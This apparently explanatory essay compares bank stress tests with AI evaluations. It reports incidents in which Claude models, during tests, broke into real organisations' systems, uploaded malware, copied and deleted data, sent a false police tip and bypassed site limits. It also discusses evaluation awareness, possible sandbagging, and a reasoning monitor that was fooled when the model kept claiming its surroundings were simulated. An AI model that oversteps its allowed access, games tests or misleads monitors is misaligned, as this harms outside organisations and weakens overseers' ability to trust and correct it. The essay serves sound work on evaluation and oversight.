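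Barr cites this case in a dispute over the Federal Reserve's own tests. Large banks had long complained that because they couldn't predict the results, they held more capital and paid out less than they otherwise would have. In December 2024 their trade associations sued, arguing that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios in draft and let the public comment, because the results set binding capital requirements. The Federal Reserve said it would, and its April 2025 proposals led to the rules it adopted in September 2026 over Barr's objection.

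Barr compares full publication to handing out exam questions in advance. He expects that models would become slow to change. He also expects that banks would object to the parts that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test. Banks might also crowd into assets that the published models treat leniently, which would expose all of them to the same mistake.

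Barr's best example of gaming is the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They gave little real protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices as a recession approached.

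The example is evidence against secrecy as well as for it. Banks found this trick while the Federal Reserve still kept much of its models secret, and supervisors dealt with it by examining what the banks had done. The Fannie Mae case doesn't isolate the effect of publication either. OFHEO might have left a secret model unrevised too, because it depended on Congress for its budget every year and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

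Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to raise those requirements by other means. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and supervisors could change the scenarios freely. Barr acknowledges that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

A secret AI test is harder to train on than a published list of failures, but outsiders can't correct its mistakes. Researchers found errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. A vendor that loses a sale because of a secret test can fairly complain if nobody can check the answer key.

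The shop could publish its method, its list of unacceptable outcomes and a random half of its conversations, and keep the other half private. Suppose a vendor's agent then fails 5 of the 500 published conversations and 20 of the 500 private ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the shop should suspect that the vendor trained on the published half. It should rely on the 4% failure rate from the private half rather than the 1% from the published half or the average of the two. If the vendor hosts the model, every run also sends the private conversations to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could train on them too, so the shop needs to write new ones from time to time.

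### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them. A few large banks created most of the complex securities, so an agency that displeased one of them could lose a lot of business. The agencies also helped design securities they would later rate, so a bank could adjust a security until it earned the rating it wanted. Many institutions could buy only securities with good ratings, so rating errors spread widely. The agencies' models were also poor, and it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the payments.

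A handful of developers make the leading AI models, so an evaluator they pay depends on a few companies for those fees. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and internal records, and the terms of that access affect how useful its review is.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter the review's conclusions. But a veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

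About two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more of its private data. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator afraid of losing its access would have had a reason to leave out.

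A company that commissions a test should settle the right to publish before anyone knows the result, and it shouldn't let the firm that tests an agent also advise the vendor on how to pass.

### Tests that reach real systems

Developers and outside testers also have to agree on where a test runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding in 2026 between Anthropic and one of its testing partners left a test environment connected to the internet. The partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead.

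Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records.

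Several things had gone wrong in the set-up. The instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access, and didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard when measuring what a model can do, so nothing blocked the attacks once the isolation failed. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its task and went on to break into outside systems.

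Nobody noticed the incidents for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a batch of records containing a fourth, from January. A second search covered 481 million records, from which an initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Testers may also choose not to isolate the system. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

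Ordinary tasks also caused trouble when tests used the live web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted real forms, got around fees and restrictions on data, and exploited a flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one case a practice copy of a government form failed to load, or the model closed it, and the model filled in the real one. In another case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic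 discovered it on 28 September.

Anthropic has since dropped some of these tests, moved others to offline copies and rebuilt others so they no longer access live sites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The shop's test is much less dangerous, but it has the same weak points. An agent with a working refund tool and a real customer list can pay out money or send customers confusing emails. The shop should use invented customers and its payment provider's test mode. Before each session, it should try to send an email and a payment from inside the test to confirm that both fail. It should also give the agent a permitted way to give up, and somebody should read the records the same day. A spending cap outside the agent's control would limit the damage if these precautions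 failed.

Automated monitoring helps, but how much depends on what the monitor reads. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the records of the three main incidents. The monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

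### Tests that a model recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, in which case the test doesn't measure how it behaves in real use. Developers call this evaluation awareness. The news site Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested, and that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on its behaviour. The model generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test.

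Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the report also considers the possibility that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer releases it or watches it less closely.

Counting how often a model writes that it thinks it is in a test is an unreliable way to measure recognition, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and what they do write can be wrong. Anthropic learned this from the Mythos 5 incident. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but by September it had withdrawn that explanation.

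Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model saw single results from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

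A model's recognition that it is being tested can therefore distort the results in either direction. Opus 4.6 behaved better when it suspected a test, which makes a system look safer than it is. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might do so less often on a real system, or they might wrongly convince themselves that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says it doesn't know how far these rates carry over to real systems.

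A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter to the shop. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the test conversations and never fails in those. Only the other n × (1 − r) conversations carry information about real use, so after n conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − r))

For 3,000 clean conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if the agent recognises none of them as tests, and 0.5% if it recognises 80%. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. The shop won't know r, the share it recognises, but can calculate how large r would have to be to change the shop's decision.

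The shop can also check for the effect directly by running the same requests in two versions. One has the usual signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User and an order number of 12345, and the other copies the details of ordinary orders. A difference in failure rates suggests that the agent responds to the signs. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since both versions may share a clue that the shop has overlooked. More realistic conversations reduce the problem, which is another advantage of OpenAI's method of forecasting failures from real traffic.

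Realism and isolation can conflict. An agent cut off from the internet may detect that nothing outside responds, while a connected one can do damage. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by using realistic conversations and tool replies with fake connections. This is harder for a model that browses the open web for hours, because nobody can build a convincing copy of the whole web.

### Reading too much into a pass

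Even a correct pass can support less than people assume. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend). But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

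If a system is low-risk only because its abilities are limited, that result stops applying when a more capable model replaces it. The shop would have the same problem if agent B caused little harm only because its refund tool stops at $200. Raising the limit to $2,000 would not change the agent's judgement, but the earlier pass would no longer apply. Testers should therefore report which features of the system the result depends on.

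A pass may also rest on a measure that doesn't match the goal. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but give no help to a person in crisis. Anthropic also warns against single-message tests, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Similarly, a shop that tests its AI system with one-message refund requests would learn little about how it handles a fraudster who spends ten minutes being friendly first.

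### Evidence that bank tests work

Defenders of stress testing can point to how investors reacted in 2009. Researchers study this by comparing a bank's share price on the day of an announcement with what the rest of the market would lead them to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The constants a and b come from the share's earlier returns. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises 2%, the expected return is 3%, so a share that rises 8% has an abnormal return of 5%. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014) found abnormal returns when regulators published the results of the 2009 test, which suggests that investors learned something new. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO, but they cite this work as evidence that the 2009 test reduced uncertainty about the banks. Later researchers report similar movements around European tests.

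This is fairly good evidence that the results informed markets. It doesn't show that the loss forecasts were right, since investors would also react to a wrong forecast if they believed it. Other news that day could also have moved prices, although nothing else as important to the banks seems to have happened.

It is much harder to show that stress tests prevent failures, because banking crises are rare. Barr notes that large American banks' main capital ratio has risen from about 5% to at least 12% since the crisis, and says that the tests contributed directly. Other new rules also raised capital over the same period, so the tests don't explain the whole increase. Early European tests passed banks that got into serious trouble soon afterwards. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, but it was supervised less strictly than the largest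 banks, so its collapse is only weak evidence against the main tests.

The Fannie Mae study partly supports defenders of stress tests. If OFHEO had kept the test's model up to date, the test would have given a warning in 2007, when both companies were still passing the version in use. That is a reason to maintain tests rather than abandon them, although regulators would still have had to act on the warning against two politically powerful companies.

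AI developers can make a similar argument. Anthropic did not think evaluation awareness was hiding important problems in Opus 4.6, because it had also examined the model's internal workings and watched it in trial deployments. It learned only in August that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. The evidence was in records that nobody had read, so the episode shows that other parts of the process can fail, but it doesn't refute the argument about awareness.

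Anthropic has now added a test based on these incidents, a misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve without going out of bounds. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.
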